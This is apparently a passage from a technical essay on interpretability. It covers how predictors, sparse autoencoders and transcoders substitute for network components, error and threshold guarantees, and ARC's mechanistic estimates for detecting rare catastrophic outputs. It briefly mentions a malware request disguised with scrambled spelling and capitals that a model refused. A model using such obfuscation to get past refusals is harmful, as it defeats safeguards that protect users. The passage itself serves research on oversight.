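Habeeb and colleagues tested their formula on a simulated rocket landing, with two versions of the rocket's dynamics and controllers that satisfy the definition with L = 1 and ε = 2. In one version, each step can multiply the existing gap by 1.101 and add 0.2 to it, so the formula allows a gap of 3.20 after ten steps and about 30,000 after a hundred. In the other, the multiplier is 0.901, and the formula allows 1.31 after ten steps and never more than about 2.02. The measured gaps were always smaller than the formula allows, and the formula was closer to them when the multiplier was below 1.

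### Why average guarantees can fail after substitution

The bound assumes that each predictor has an error of at most ε on the input it receives, y′, which the original network might never produce. A worst-case guarantee still applies if its domain includes y′. An average guarantee may not, because it gives no weight to inputs that the original network never produces.

Suppose a network has a first stage that outputs only 0 or 1 and a second stage that doubles its input. The first predictor outputs 0.01 or 1.01 instead, so its error is always 0.01. The second predictor computes 2y + 500·y·(y − 1). The extra term is zero when y is 0 or 1, so the predictor's average error on data from the original network is zero. But when the second predictor receives 1.01 from the first, it outputs 7.07, where the original network outputs 2.

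What went wrong is that the second predictor reacts violently to small changes. Splitting the error differently shows how to rule this out:

|g(y′) − f(y)| ≤ |g(y′) − g(y)| + |g(y) − f(y)|.

The second term involves only y, the input that the original network produces, so an average guarantee covers it. The first term depends on how much the predictor g, rather than the original stage f, can amplify a difference between its inputs. If that factor is at most M, the RMS error after the stage is at most M times the incoming RMS error, plus the predictor's own RMS error. Average guarantees can therefore bound the error after substitution, but only when combined with a limit on how sharply the predictors respond. In the example, M is about 500, which is why an error of 0.01 turned into an error of 5. Researchers who fit predictors to recorded activations seldom report such a limit.

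### A hand-written replacement for curve detectors

Replacing a component with its predictor also tests the explanation behind the predictor. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation captured whatever that performance required from the component.

An early attempt involved InceptionV1, an image classifier with a family of neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. Chris Olah avoided looking at the original while making the first artificial version, to reduce the risk of copying it. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many sizes and angles approximately as the natural ones did.

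The researchers also made a preliminary attempt to replace the network's curve neurons with a hand-written version. Setting the neurons' activations to zero reduced the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and putting in the hand-written version recovered about half of that loss. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who founded ARC, said he thought that replacing pieces of a network without degrading its performance was "the right game to be playing", and that success would be stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks.

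Christiano had doubts about this result. The sample was small enough that the effect could be partly noise. The figure of one half also depends on how much damage zeroing does. Zeroing neurons may hurt a network much more than never having had them, and then even a crude stand-in with roughly the right statistics would recover a good part of the loss. The hand-written neurons left a loss of about 1.65%, half of the 3.3% caused by zeroing. If zeroing had caused a 33% loss, the same neurons with the same remaining loss would have recovered 95%.

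Christiano wanted a replacement that works at least as well as the original, and thought more effort could achieve this. For instance, the hand-written version worked in greyscale, while the original neurons respond to colour. Christiano also suggested letting the replacement be any efficient function of the earlier neurons, even one with a different architecture, which would make it a predictor in the sense used here. Curve detectors may be among the easiest neurons to replace, so success with them would show little about a neuron picked at random.

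### Errors of the same size can have different effects

Later work used sparse autoencoders to replace whole layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features, chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it to keep both the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of active features low. The reconstruction is an approximate prediction of the layer's output, and the training objective is an average error of the kind defined above.

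Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested whether a small error of this kind has a small effect on the model. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on about two million tokens (words and word fragments), replaced the activations at one layer at a time with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured how much its next-token predictions changed. For comparison, Gurnee replaced the activations with a random point at the same distance from the true ones. The reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, depending on the layer.

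Gurnee measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if the model gives every possible next token the same probability as before. Gurnee preferred it to the model's loss, which depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and after the substitution it gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the first token is correct, the loss stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.04. Some readers of the post replied that such shifts among wrong tokens may be noise that needs no explanation. The choice made little difference in this experiment, because the loss also rose two to four times as much for the reconstruction.

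Gurnee found that the gap remained when the substitution affected a single token, so errors that build up across a text weren't the cause. The gap was also unrelated to how rare a token was. For autoencoders trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. When Gurnee compared each reconstruction with 500 random points, many reconstructions were unremarkable and some were very bad.

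Distance measures the size of an error but not its direction, and the next stage can be much more sensitive to some directions than others. If it computes 10a + 0.1b, an error of 0.1 in a changes the result by 1, while the same error in b changes it by 0.01. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that this accounts for most of Gurnee's gap. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but Gurnee's random errors pointed in all directions equally, including many that the model may barely use. Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result for such errors, but when they used random errors shaped like the differences between real activations, the autoencoder's errors no longer had an unusually large effect. The two had nearly the same effect at layer 6, where they did most of their work, though results at other layers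 varied considerably.

This removes the reason for calling the errors pathological, but the substitution is no more accurate, since it changes the model's predictions by the same amount whatever we compare that change with. Together, the two experiments show that the size of an error, without its direction, is a poor guide to its effect on the rest of the network.

The errors are also partly predictable. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2025, reports that a linear function of the layer's original activations can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. Larger autoencoders also mostly have large errors on the same passages of text as smaller ones. Lowering the average error with a larger autoencoder therefore doesn't guarantee small errors on the worst passages.

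Sometimes the error contains information that the network needs. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) reports tests of a system that detects defects in images from 40 categories. The score was the probability that the system rates a random defective image as more suspicious than a random normal one. It was 0.872 with the original activations and 0.837 with only the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Guessing would score 0.5, so the reconstruction kept most, but not all, of the information the detector used.

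### How well do replacement models match?

The most ambitious substitutions span many layers at once. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads and a block of ordinary neurons called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder and left the attention heads unchanged. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a block's output from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

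Their largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of which were active on a typical token, and its average normalised reconstruction error was 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the resulting "replacement model" had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model, a transcoder with 30 million features had a normalised error of 21.7%.

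The 50% figure comes from a deliberately difficult test. To leave out "boring" tokens, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, where many next words are obvious. But matching the top token is a lenient standard, because two models can agree on it while assigning very different probabilities. The replacement model also used the original's attention heads, so it did not have to predict that half of each layer.

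Ameisen and colleagues give two reasons why modest errors at each layer lead to disagreement on half the prompts. Errors can compound from layer to layer, and the transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations altered by its own earlier errors. Each transcoder feature also outputs zero until its pre-activation passes a threshold, then jumps to a positive value. A tiny change in the input can therefore cause a jump in the output, so no finite stretch factor M exists, and the argument that relies on M to preserve average guarantees doesn't apply.

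The errors were also concentrated where a safety researcher would want accuracy. One test prompt used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, and the model refused. When Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace the refusal back to the prompt, nearly everything they found on the scrambled words was reconstruction error, which has no interpretation. This didn't surprise them, because the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training data.

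For a single prompt, a "local replacement model" adds the missing error back in at every layer and keeps the attention patterns fixed. It matches the original model perfectly on that prompt, but it would do so with any transcoder, however bad, since g(x) plus f(x) − g(x) is always f(x). The informative test is to disturb both models and check whether they still agree. One layer after the disturbance, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over further layers, with larger errors in the sizes of the changes than in their directions.

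In another test, on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues used the local model to estimate how strongly each feature influences others, then compared these estimates with the effects of switching features off in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72. The estimates are therefore useful for deciding which features to look at first, but a rank correlation doesn't test whether their sizes are right.

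No later result has clearly surpassed the 50% figure. Barez and colleagues still cite it in their November 2026 survey as the rate of agreement after full replacement. Several 2026 studies help explain what limits it.

How well a network keeps its accuracy depends partly on how much of it the predictors replace. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that replacing only the last two or last five MLPs in a 12-layer image model left its accuracy close to normal, while replacing all of them at every position in the image reduced it. Results were similar for cross-layer and ordinary transcoders. The drop would be expected if errors grow with the number of layers replaced, but the early layers may also be harder to predict in their own right, which is the explanation the paper favours.

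A second factor is how simple the predictor has to be. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to image generators and uses the same training recipe for two of them. In FLUX.1[dev], the normalised errors for the part that handles the image ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across layers, with 137 to 584 features active at a time. In SD3.5-medium, they ranged from 0.013 to 0.062, with 867 to 2,986 active features. SD3.5-medium's activations are smaller, so the fixed penalty on active features had less effect. The lower error came with a longer explanation for every output, which a comparison of error rates alone would not show.

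One approximation can fit a layer's outputs better than another and still be a worse replacement for the layer. The clearest evidence comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which mainly studies Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. As an alternative to transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the few dozen most active of the model's own neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. This approximated the layers' outputs worse than a constant guess would, with unexplained variance above 100%. They then trained a single linear map per layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. The corrected version still explained much less of the variance than transcoders did, but it disturbed the model's predictions less when put into the model. Adding terms to the correction improved the variance explained but not the predictions.

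Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. The comparison is slightly uneven, because they trained the linear map partly to reduce the disturbance, which gives it an advantage over any transcoder trained only for reconstruction. Even so, it shows that the predictor that explains more variance can be the worse one to put into a network.

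They also compared how each layer's outputs and its transcoder's outputs respond to the same small changes in input. A score of 1 means that the two patterns of response are proportional, and a transcoder at layer 22 scored about 0.3. Nearly all of this came from features that closely copy a single neuron of the original model, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. Training the transcoder to approximate the layer's outputs left its response to small changes largely unconstrained, as with the rippling component explained as "outputs x1".

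## What does predicting the side of a threshold guarantee?

Threshold prediction asks less of an explanation than approximate prediction does. Given a fixed value τ, the predictor g only has to fall on the same side of τ as the component f:

g(x) > τ exactly when f(x) > τ, for every x in D.

An output equal to τ counts as below it. A weaker claim covers most inputs instead of all of them by limiting the disagreement rate, which is the fraction of inputs on which the outputs of f and g fall on opposite sides of τ.

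In the running example with τ = 1, the neuron exceeds the threshold where x1 + 0.98·x2 is more than 1.5, a triangle in one corner that covers about 11.76% of the square. The adder explanation exceeds it where x1 + x2 is more than 1.5, a slightly larger triangle that covers 12.5%. The first triangle lies inside the second, so f and g fall on different sides of the threshold only in the region between them, about 0.74% of the square. At (0.51, 1), for instance, the neuron outputs 0.99 and the explanation predicts 1.01.

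### The margin lemma

If we have a worst-case bound on g's error, we can tell for which inputs to trust g's predicted side of the threshold without running f. The margin of a prediction is its distance from the threshold, |g(x) − τ|.

**Margin lemma.** Suppose |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in D. If |g(x) − τ| > ε, then f(x) and g(x) are on the same side of τ.

*Proof.* If g(x) > τ + ε, then f(x) ≥ g(x) − ε > τ. If g(x) < τ − ε, then f(x) ≤ g(x) + ε < τ.

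The adder explanation has ε = 0.02, so the lemma applies wherever g is below 0.98 or above 1.02. It doesn't cover the band of inputs with x1 + x2 between 1.48 and 1.52, whose area is (0.52² − 0.48²)/2 = 0.02. The lemma therefore guarantees agreement on 98% of the square, while actual agreement is 99.26%. Because g is never too low, we can narrow the doubtful predictions to those between 1 and 1.02, which cover 0.98% of the square.

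The lemma guarantees less when more outputs fall near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 and a component outputs only 0.99 or 1.01, a predictor with an error of 0.02 can get the side wrong on every input.

Most published explanations come with an average error, which gives a weaker result. Wherever f and g disagree about the side, the error is at least as large as the margin. So for any distance t, either g is within t of the threshold or the error is more than t, and

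disagreement rate ≤ P(|g(x) − τ| ≤ t) + (RMS error / t)².

For the adder explanation, setting t = 0.06 makes the first term 6% and the second 3.7%. Someone who knew only the explanation's RMS error of 0.0115 could conclude that it predicts the wrong side of the threshold on at most 9.7% of inputs. That bound is about thirteen times the true rate.

The converse of the lemma is false. The predictor 1 + 1,000·(f(x) − 1) is above 1 exactly when the neuron's output f(x) is, so it is a perfect threshold predictor. But at (1, 1) it predicts 481 for an output of 1.48, and at (0, 0) it predicts −999 for an output of 0.

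### Choosing among several outputs

When a component outputs a list of scores, its users may care only about which is largest. Eleftheriadis and colleagues call two networks argmax equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same output, and top-k argsort equivalent if their k highest-scoring outputs are always the same and in the same order. With two outputs, argmax equivalence is a threshold claim about the difference between the scores, where τ = 0.

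The margin lemma also applies to predicting which score is highest, with 2ε in place of ε, because the leading score could be ε too high while the runner-up is ε too low. Suppose a predictor gives the scores (0.50, 0.46, 0.04), each correct to within 0.015. The first true score is at least 0.485 and the second is at most 0.475, so the first is the highest. If the predictor gives (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), the true scores could be (0.485, 0.495, 0.02), which would make the second the highest. To guarantee the top k scores in order, each of the k + 1 highest predicted scores must differ from the next by more than 2ε.

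Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that two classifiers can be equivalent to within ε but sometimes choose different classes. Classifiers can also choose the same class every time without being equivalent to within ε, since multiplying every score by 1,000 changes the scores enormously but leaves their ranking the same. Requiring only that the chosen class match, which is called argmax equivalence, doesn't make equivalence easier to prove. Teuber and colleagues show that deciding argmax equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, which puts it in the same difficulty class as deciding equivalence to within ε. No known method is fast on every problem in that class.

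Agreement about a side or a ranking is transitive, which is an advantage over agreement to within ε. If someone simplifies an explanation fifty times and no step changes the predicted side on any input, the last version still predicts the right side everywhere. If each step changes the side on 0.1% of inputs, the last version is wrong on at most 5%.

### From one threshold to many

Each further threshold narrows down the output. The neuron in the running example outputs values from 0 to 1.48. Suppose we can predict which side of each of the fourteen thresholds 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.4 its output is on. For the input (0.6, 0.5), we learn that the output is above 0.5 and not above 0.6. The actual output is 0.59. In general, thresholds spaced h apart across the whole range place the output in an interval of length at most h, so guessing the midpoint gives an error of at most h/2. Halving this bound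 takes about twice as many thresholds.

Predicting the correct side of every possible threshold is equivalent to predicting the output exactly. If f(x) and g(x) differ, they fall on opposite sides of any threshold between them.

The same reasoning links threshold prediction to the average error. On a given input, f and g disagree at exactly the thresholds between f(x) and g(x), which form an interval of length |f(x) − g(x)|. Averaging over inputs gives

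E|f(x) − g(x)| = ∫ (disagreement rate at τ) dτ.

The adder explanation has a mean absolute error of about 0.0096. Dividing this by the length of the threshold range from 0 to 1.5 gives an average disagreement rate of 0.64%, close to the 0.74% at τ = 1. A low mean error therefore guarantees a low disagreement rate at a typical threshold, but the rate can still be high at a particular threshold.

### Why zero is special in ReLU networks

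For most components, knowing which side of one threshold an output falls on leaves a wide range of possible outputs. ReLU networks are an exception when the threshold is zero and the prediction covers every neuron's pre-activation.

Once we know which neurons in the first layer are on, meaning that their pre-activations are positive, each neuron in that layer outputs either 0 or a known weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The second layer's pre-activations are weighted sums of those, so they too are linear formulas in the inputs, and the argument repeats layer by layer. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) states the general rule: fixing the on/off states of the preceding neurons makes each pre-activation a linear function of the input. (That paper treats networks without biases. With biases, the formulas gain constants.)

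The full list of on/off states is the network's activation pattern, which *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) uses to interpret ReLU networks. The inputs that share a pattern form a region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that each region is convex, so the straight line between any two inputs in a region stays inside it.

The two-neuron network of Eleftheriadis and colleagues shows how this works. Its pre-activations are

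z1 = −2·x1 + x2 + 1 and z2 = x1 + 2·x2 + 1,

and its first output is y1 = 2·ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + 2. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, z2 is always positive, so only two of the four conceivable patterns occur.

| State of the first neuron | Where it occurs | Formula for y1 |
|---|---|---|
| On | x2 ≥ 2·x1 − 1, three quarters of the square | 3 − 5·x1 |
| Off | x2 < 2·x1 − 1, one quarter of the square | 1 − x1 − 2·x2 |

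Someone who can predict this one yes-or-no fact can therefore calculate y1 exactly. A wrong prediction causes an error of 2|z1|, because the neuron's outgoing weight is 2. At (1, 0), where z1 is −1, the wrong formula gives −2 instead of 0. The error is almost zero very close to the boundary, where both formulas give nearly the same answer.

The guarantee is limited because the formulas come from the weights and the predictor must cover every neuron. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2^n patterns, though many never occur. Exact prediction does not always require the full pattern, because two patterns that differ only in a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero give the same formula. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) therefore defines regions with a common pattern separately from regions with a common formula.

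At τ = 0, the margin lemma certifies nothing on the eighth of the square where the adder explanation outputs exactly 0, because the margin there is zero. Applying the lemma instead to the pre-activations, which also differ by at most 0.02, again certifies 98% of the square.

### One-sided guarantees

A threshold claim combines two claims that can be made and checked separately. "The neuron fires whenever A holds" gives a sufficient condition for a high output, and "the neuron never fires unless B holds" gives a necessary one. If A and B are the same condition, the two claims together perfectly predict which side of the threshold the output is on. If A is narrower than B, the neuron may or may not fire when B holds but A doesn't.

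In the running example, the neuron exceeds 1 whenever both inputs are above 0.76, and only if x1 is above 0.52. These conditions are easy to remember, but on 42% of the square they don't determine whether the neuron exceeds 1. The margin lemma gives much tighter conditions: f is above τ whenever g is above τ + ε, and only if g is at least τ − ε.

In *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations*, Lynch (2025) uses a pair of thresholds to explain complicated networks through simple ones. The networks are designed by hand and loosely modelled on the brain, with neurons that either fire or don't. They must recognise concepts built out of smaller concepts when only some of the parts are present. Suppose a concept has ten parts and the thresholds are 50% and 80%. Its neurons must fire if at least eight parts are present and stay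 silent if fewer than five are. With five, six or seven parts, either outcome is acceptable. The same rule decides whether each part is itself present, down to the lowest level.

The simple networks represent each concept with one reliable neuron, while the complicated ones use many neurons, some of which have failed. Lynch first tried to prove that a complicated network fires exactly when a single simple network does. This condition was too strong because the two networks had to match even in the middle ground, where the task doesn't specify an answer.

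Lynch compares the complicated network with two simple networks that differ only in their firing threshold. One needs eight parts to fire and the other needs five. Lynch proves that whenever the eight-part network fires, nearly all the corresponding neurons in the complicated network fire too, and that whenever the five-part network doesn't fire, none of those neurons do. Together these results show that the complicated network works as intended, although neither simple network predicts its behavior on every input.

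The gap between the two thresholds has to be wide enough to allow for failed neurons. If a tenth of the neurons for each part have failed, eight parts provide only as much input as 7.2 intact ones. Lynch therefore requires the lower threshold to be at most 90% of the upper one in this case, and lower still when some connections are also missing. The proofs rely on knowledge of how the networks were built, so they don't transfer directly to trained networks. But explanations of trained neurons could reasonably take the same form, since these neurons often respond reliably to clear examples and unpredictably to borderline ones.

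### Base rates, precision and recall

A worthless prediction can have a low disagreement rate. The neuron in the running example exceeds 1 on 11.8% of inputs, its base rate for that threshold, so predicting "never above 1" is right on 88.2% of inputs without using any information about them. For a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, predicting "never fires" is right 99.9% of the time.

Three other measures ignore the inputs on which both the prediction and the component are low:

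- **Precision** is the fraction of inputs predicted to be high on which the component really is high.
- **Recall** is the fraction of inputs with a high output that the prediction identifies.
- **Intersection over union** (IoU) is the number of inputs that are high according to both, divided by the number that are high according to at least one.

Perfect precision means the neuron fires whenever the condition holds, and perfect recall means it never fires unless the condition holds. IoU is perfect only if both are true for the same condition. These are the scores for four predictions of when the neuron exceeds 1.

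| Predicted to exceed 1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When x1 + x2 > 1.5 (the adder explanation) | 99.3% | 94.0% | 100% | 94.0% |
| When both inputs are above 0.75 | 94.5% | 99.8% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| When x1 is above 0.5 | 61.8% | 23.5% | 100% | 23.5% |
| Never | 88.2% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

By accuracy, "never" beats "when x1 is above 0.5", although only the second contains any information about the neuron.

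Precision and recall also mislead when used alone. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "dog" has perfect precision, because the neuron responds to every dog, but its recall is two thirds. "Animal" has perfect recall but a precision of one half. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. They then tested scoring methods by taking a correct explanation and either removing a random half of the inputs it covered or adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. Accuracy often barely changed, but IoU fell in both cases. For a neuron that fires on one input in a thousand, doubling the coverage lowers accuracy from 100% to 99.9% but halves the IoU.

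Base rates matter most when someone uses a threshold prediction as an alarm, for example to flag inputs that strongly activate a component linked to dangerous behaviour. Suppose the alarm catches 99% of such inputs and goes off by mistake on 1% of the others. If one input in ten strongly activates the component, 92% of alarms are correct, but if only one in a thousand does, 9% are. Precision measured on a test set with many such inputs is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use. When these inputs are very rare, one also needs to know how often the component crosses the threshold, which random sampling may not reveal.

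### Skipping inactive neurons

Some language models already use threshold predictions to save computation. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) studies models in which each MLP neuron computes two weighted sums, applies a ReLU to the first, and multiplies the results. If the first sum is negative, the neuron outputs 0 whatever the second sum is. On a typical token, about 90% of the neurons output 0 for this reason. If a program could predict which neurons these are, it could skip them without changing the model's output.

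If the program wrongly predicts that a neuron is active, the model only does some unnecessary arithmetic, but if the program misses an active neuron, the model loses that neuron's contribution. A useful predictor therefore needs high recall but can have low precision.

Serbin and colleagues approximate the first sum in each layer with a calculation that takes less compute and passes the input through, for example, 256 intermediate numbers. The approximate sums separated active from inactive neurons well, but many active neurons had approximate sums below zero, so a cut-off at zero would have missed them. Instead, they gave each neuron its own cut-off using a few thousand tokens of text. They set the cut-offs more cautiously for neurons with a larger effect on the layer's output.

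In one example with a seven-billion-parameter model, the program marks half of the neurons as possibly active. Computing their first sums then shows that only a tenth of all the neurons are active, so the program's precision is about 20%. The layer still needs 3.8 times fewer multiplications. With these settings, the whole model ran 1.64 times as fast, and its average benchmark score fell from 38.92% to 38.78%.

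*SparseInfer* (2024) uses an even cruder predictor, based only on the signs of the weights and inputs. It too has an adjustable setting that makes it skip neurons less readily.

Missed neurons can hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. Serbin and colleagues also tested Deja Vu, an earlier method with trained predictors, which gave the same 1.64-fold speed-up on this model. With Deja Vu, the model's score on an easy science test fell only from 75.42% to 75.21%, but its score on a programming test fell from 17.68% to 2.44%. An average over ordinary text could easily hide a loss like that.

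### Guarantees for confident inputs

Two classifiers are most likely to disagree on inputs where neither is confident, so Teuber and colleagues propose a guarantee that excludes such inputs. They consider an engineer who removes neurons from a trusted network to make it faster and wants to know whether the smaller network still behaves the same way. The smaller network is δ-Top-1 equivalent to the original if it outputs the same class on every input for which the original's confidence is at least δ.

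Confidence here means the output of the softmax function, which turns scores z1, …, zn into probabilities:

softmax_i(z) = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_n)).

A high confidence implies a margin between the scores. If class i has probability at least δ, then (1 − δ)·e^(z_i) is at least δ times the sum of the other exponentials, and so at least δ·e^(z_j) for any single other class j. Taking logarithms gives

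z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9 the margin is about 2.2, and for δ = 0.99 it is about 4.6. By the margin lemma for several outputs, if every score of the smaller network is within 1 of the original's, the two networks choose the same class whenever the original gives its top class a probability of at least 0.9, because the margin of 2.2 is more than twice the allowed difference of 1.

The margin and the confidence are interchangeable with two classes, but with more classes an input can have the required margin and less than the required confidence. With five classes, for instance, an input with a margin of 2.2 can have a confidence of only 69%. A proof that covers every input with the required margin is still valid, because those inputs include all the ones with the required confidence. But an apparent counterexample found using the margin refutes the claim only if it also has the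 required confidence.

Teuber and colleagues built a tool called VeryDiff to prove such guarantees. It analyses both networks and also tracks how far apart their values can be at each layer. They tested it on small networks that sort particle jets from the Large Hadron Collider into five classes, paired with versions that had 10% to 50% of their neurons removed and were then trained further. The longer preprint, *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), reports tests of 1,600 claims covering different networks, input ranges and confidence levels. VeryDiff found counterexamples to 1,427 of them. It proved 77 of the remaining 173, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, proved 18.

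Some of the smaller networks had lost much of their accuracy, which helps explain the large number of false claims. In one successful case, removing 10% of the neurons had barely affected accuracy, and VeryDiff took 300 seconds to prove agreement at 90% confidence. VeryDiff did better on networks that distinguish two varieties of rice, proving 347 of 1,152 claims about networks trained further after losing neurons.

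Raising the confidence threshold δ makes a claim easier to prove but less useful, because it covers fewer inputs. For three of the particle networks, both tools succeeded only at a threshold of 99.99999%, which may exclude nearly every input. The guarantee also depends on the original network's confidence being meaningful, and two networks can agree on a wrong answer.

The same definition could apply to an explanation that predicts a model's answers. But a user would have to run the original model to find out whether the guarantee covers an input, because that depends on the model's confidence. The margin lemma avoids this by basing its guarantee on the explanation's own margin.

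### When the size of the output matters

Threshold predictions are poor for estimating sums. If a later neuron adds the outputs of 100 ReLU neurons, and we know only that each output is at most 1, the sum could be anything from 0 to 100. Even with thresholds spaced 0.1 apart, the possible sums span a range of 10. But inactive ReLU neurons add no uncertainty, because their outputs are exactly 0.

Some components also carry information in how active they are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model, trained on Python code, that has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens, which gives a rough measure of nesting depth. A second head applies a threshold to this average and is active only inside nested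 lists. A threshold explanation suits the second head, but for the first head it would leave out the measure of depth.

The omission matters because the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. A flat list with one open bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, and a nested list with two in ten tokens gives 0.2. But a nested list with two open brackets in forty tokens gives 0.05, less than the short flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. It did fail, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. "Active inside lists" would have been a correct threshold explanation of the first head in all three examples, but it would not have predicted the failure.

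In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders whose features could only be 0 or 1. They did this because many ordinary features are interpretable only when strongly active, and variation in strength can carry information that nobody can interpret. The binary features were easier to interpret, but they reconstructed the network's activations less accurately, and they included more uninterpretable features that were active on a very large share of inputs. When they adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features were active, the ordinary features scored slightly better.

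## What can be predicted about average and rare outputs?

Average prediction requires an explanation to give only a component's mean output, not its output on any particular input. We can work out the mean for the neuron in the running example from its weights. The pre-activation x1 + 0.98·x2 − 0.5 averages 0.49 over the unit square. The ReLU replaces the negative values in one corner with zero, which raises the mean by about 0.021, so the neuron's mean output is about 0.511. The adder explanation gives a mean of 0.521.

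Sampling would give a similar answer more slowly. The mean of N randomly drawn outputs typically differs from the true mean by the standard deviation divided by √N. This neuron's standard deviation is 0.37, so reducing the typical error to 0.01 takes about 1,400 runs, and reducing it to 0.001 takes about 140,000.

Accuracies and probabilities are averages too. Accuracy is the mean score when each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and the base rate is the mean score when each output above a threshold counts as 1 and all others as 0. Sampling is least reliable for rare outputs. The neuron's output exceeds 1.479 only in a tiny triangle at the corner (1, 1), whose area is ½ × 0.001 × 0.001/0.98, or about one two-millionth of the square. A million random inputs would more likely than not all miss the triangle, and the estimated probability would then be zero.

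ARC wants to extend this kind of calculation from one neuron to whole networks. It judges an explanation of a network by the mechanistic estimate the explanation yields.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* explains what such estimates would be for. Suppose a developer has a catastrophe detector, a program that reads a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The developer searches for inputs that make the detector's average output high, then trains the model to lower that average. If catastrophes are rare even on those inputs, sampling almost never finds one, so the developer can't measure the average well enough to reduce it.

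Now suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds on one input in a million. If an analysis of the model and the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find a single case. By ARC's count, estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million runs. Each condition would occur only about once in those runs, so the estimates would be rough. A hundred times as many runs would reduce the error in each estimate to about 10%.

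The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, a catastrophe would happen on one input in a million, a trillion times as often as if they were independent, but measuring each condition separately would give the same results. Evidence of independence therefore has to come from the structure of the model and its inputs.

ARC expects real networks to have far more complicated structure than this. The explanations could be as large as the networks themselves and written in a formal language for an algorithm to use, and ARC doesn't expect anyone to read them. A later section considers whether such an explanation gives anybody understanding.

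### The matching sampling principle

ARC uses sampling as the standard for how good a mechanistic estimate should be. Averaging a network's outputs on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do as well in about the same time, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

ARC starts with a simple version. Let M_θ be a network with weights θ. For every architecture there should be an estimation algorithm G, and for every choice of θ there should be an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. For every ε, the algorithm must then meet three conditions:

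1. G takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. The squared error is no worse than sampling's: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

For the neuron in the running example, ε = 0.1 allows the time of about 100 runs and an error of up to 0.037.

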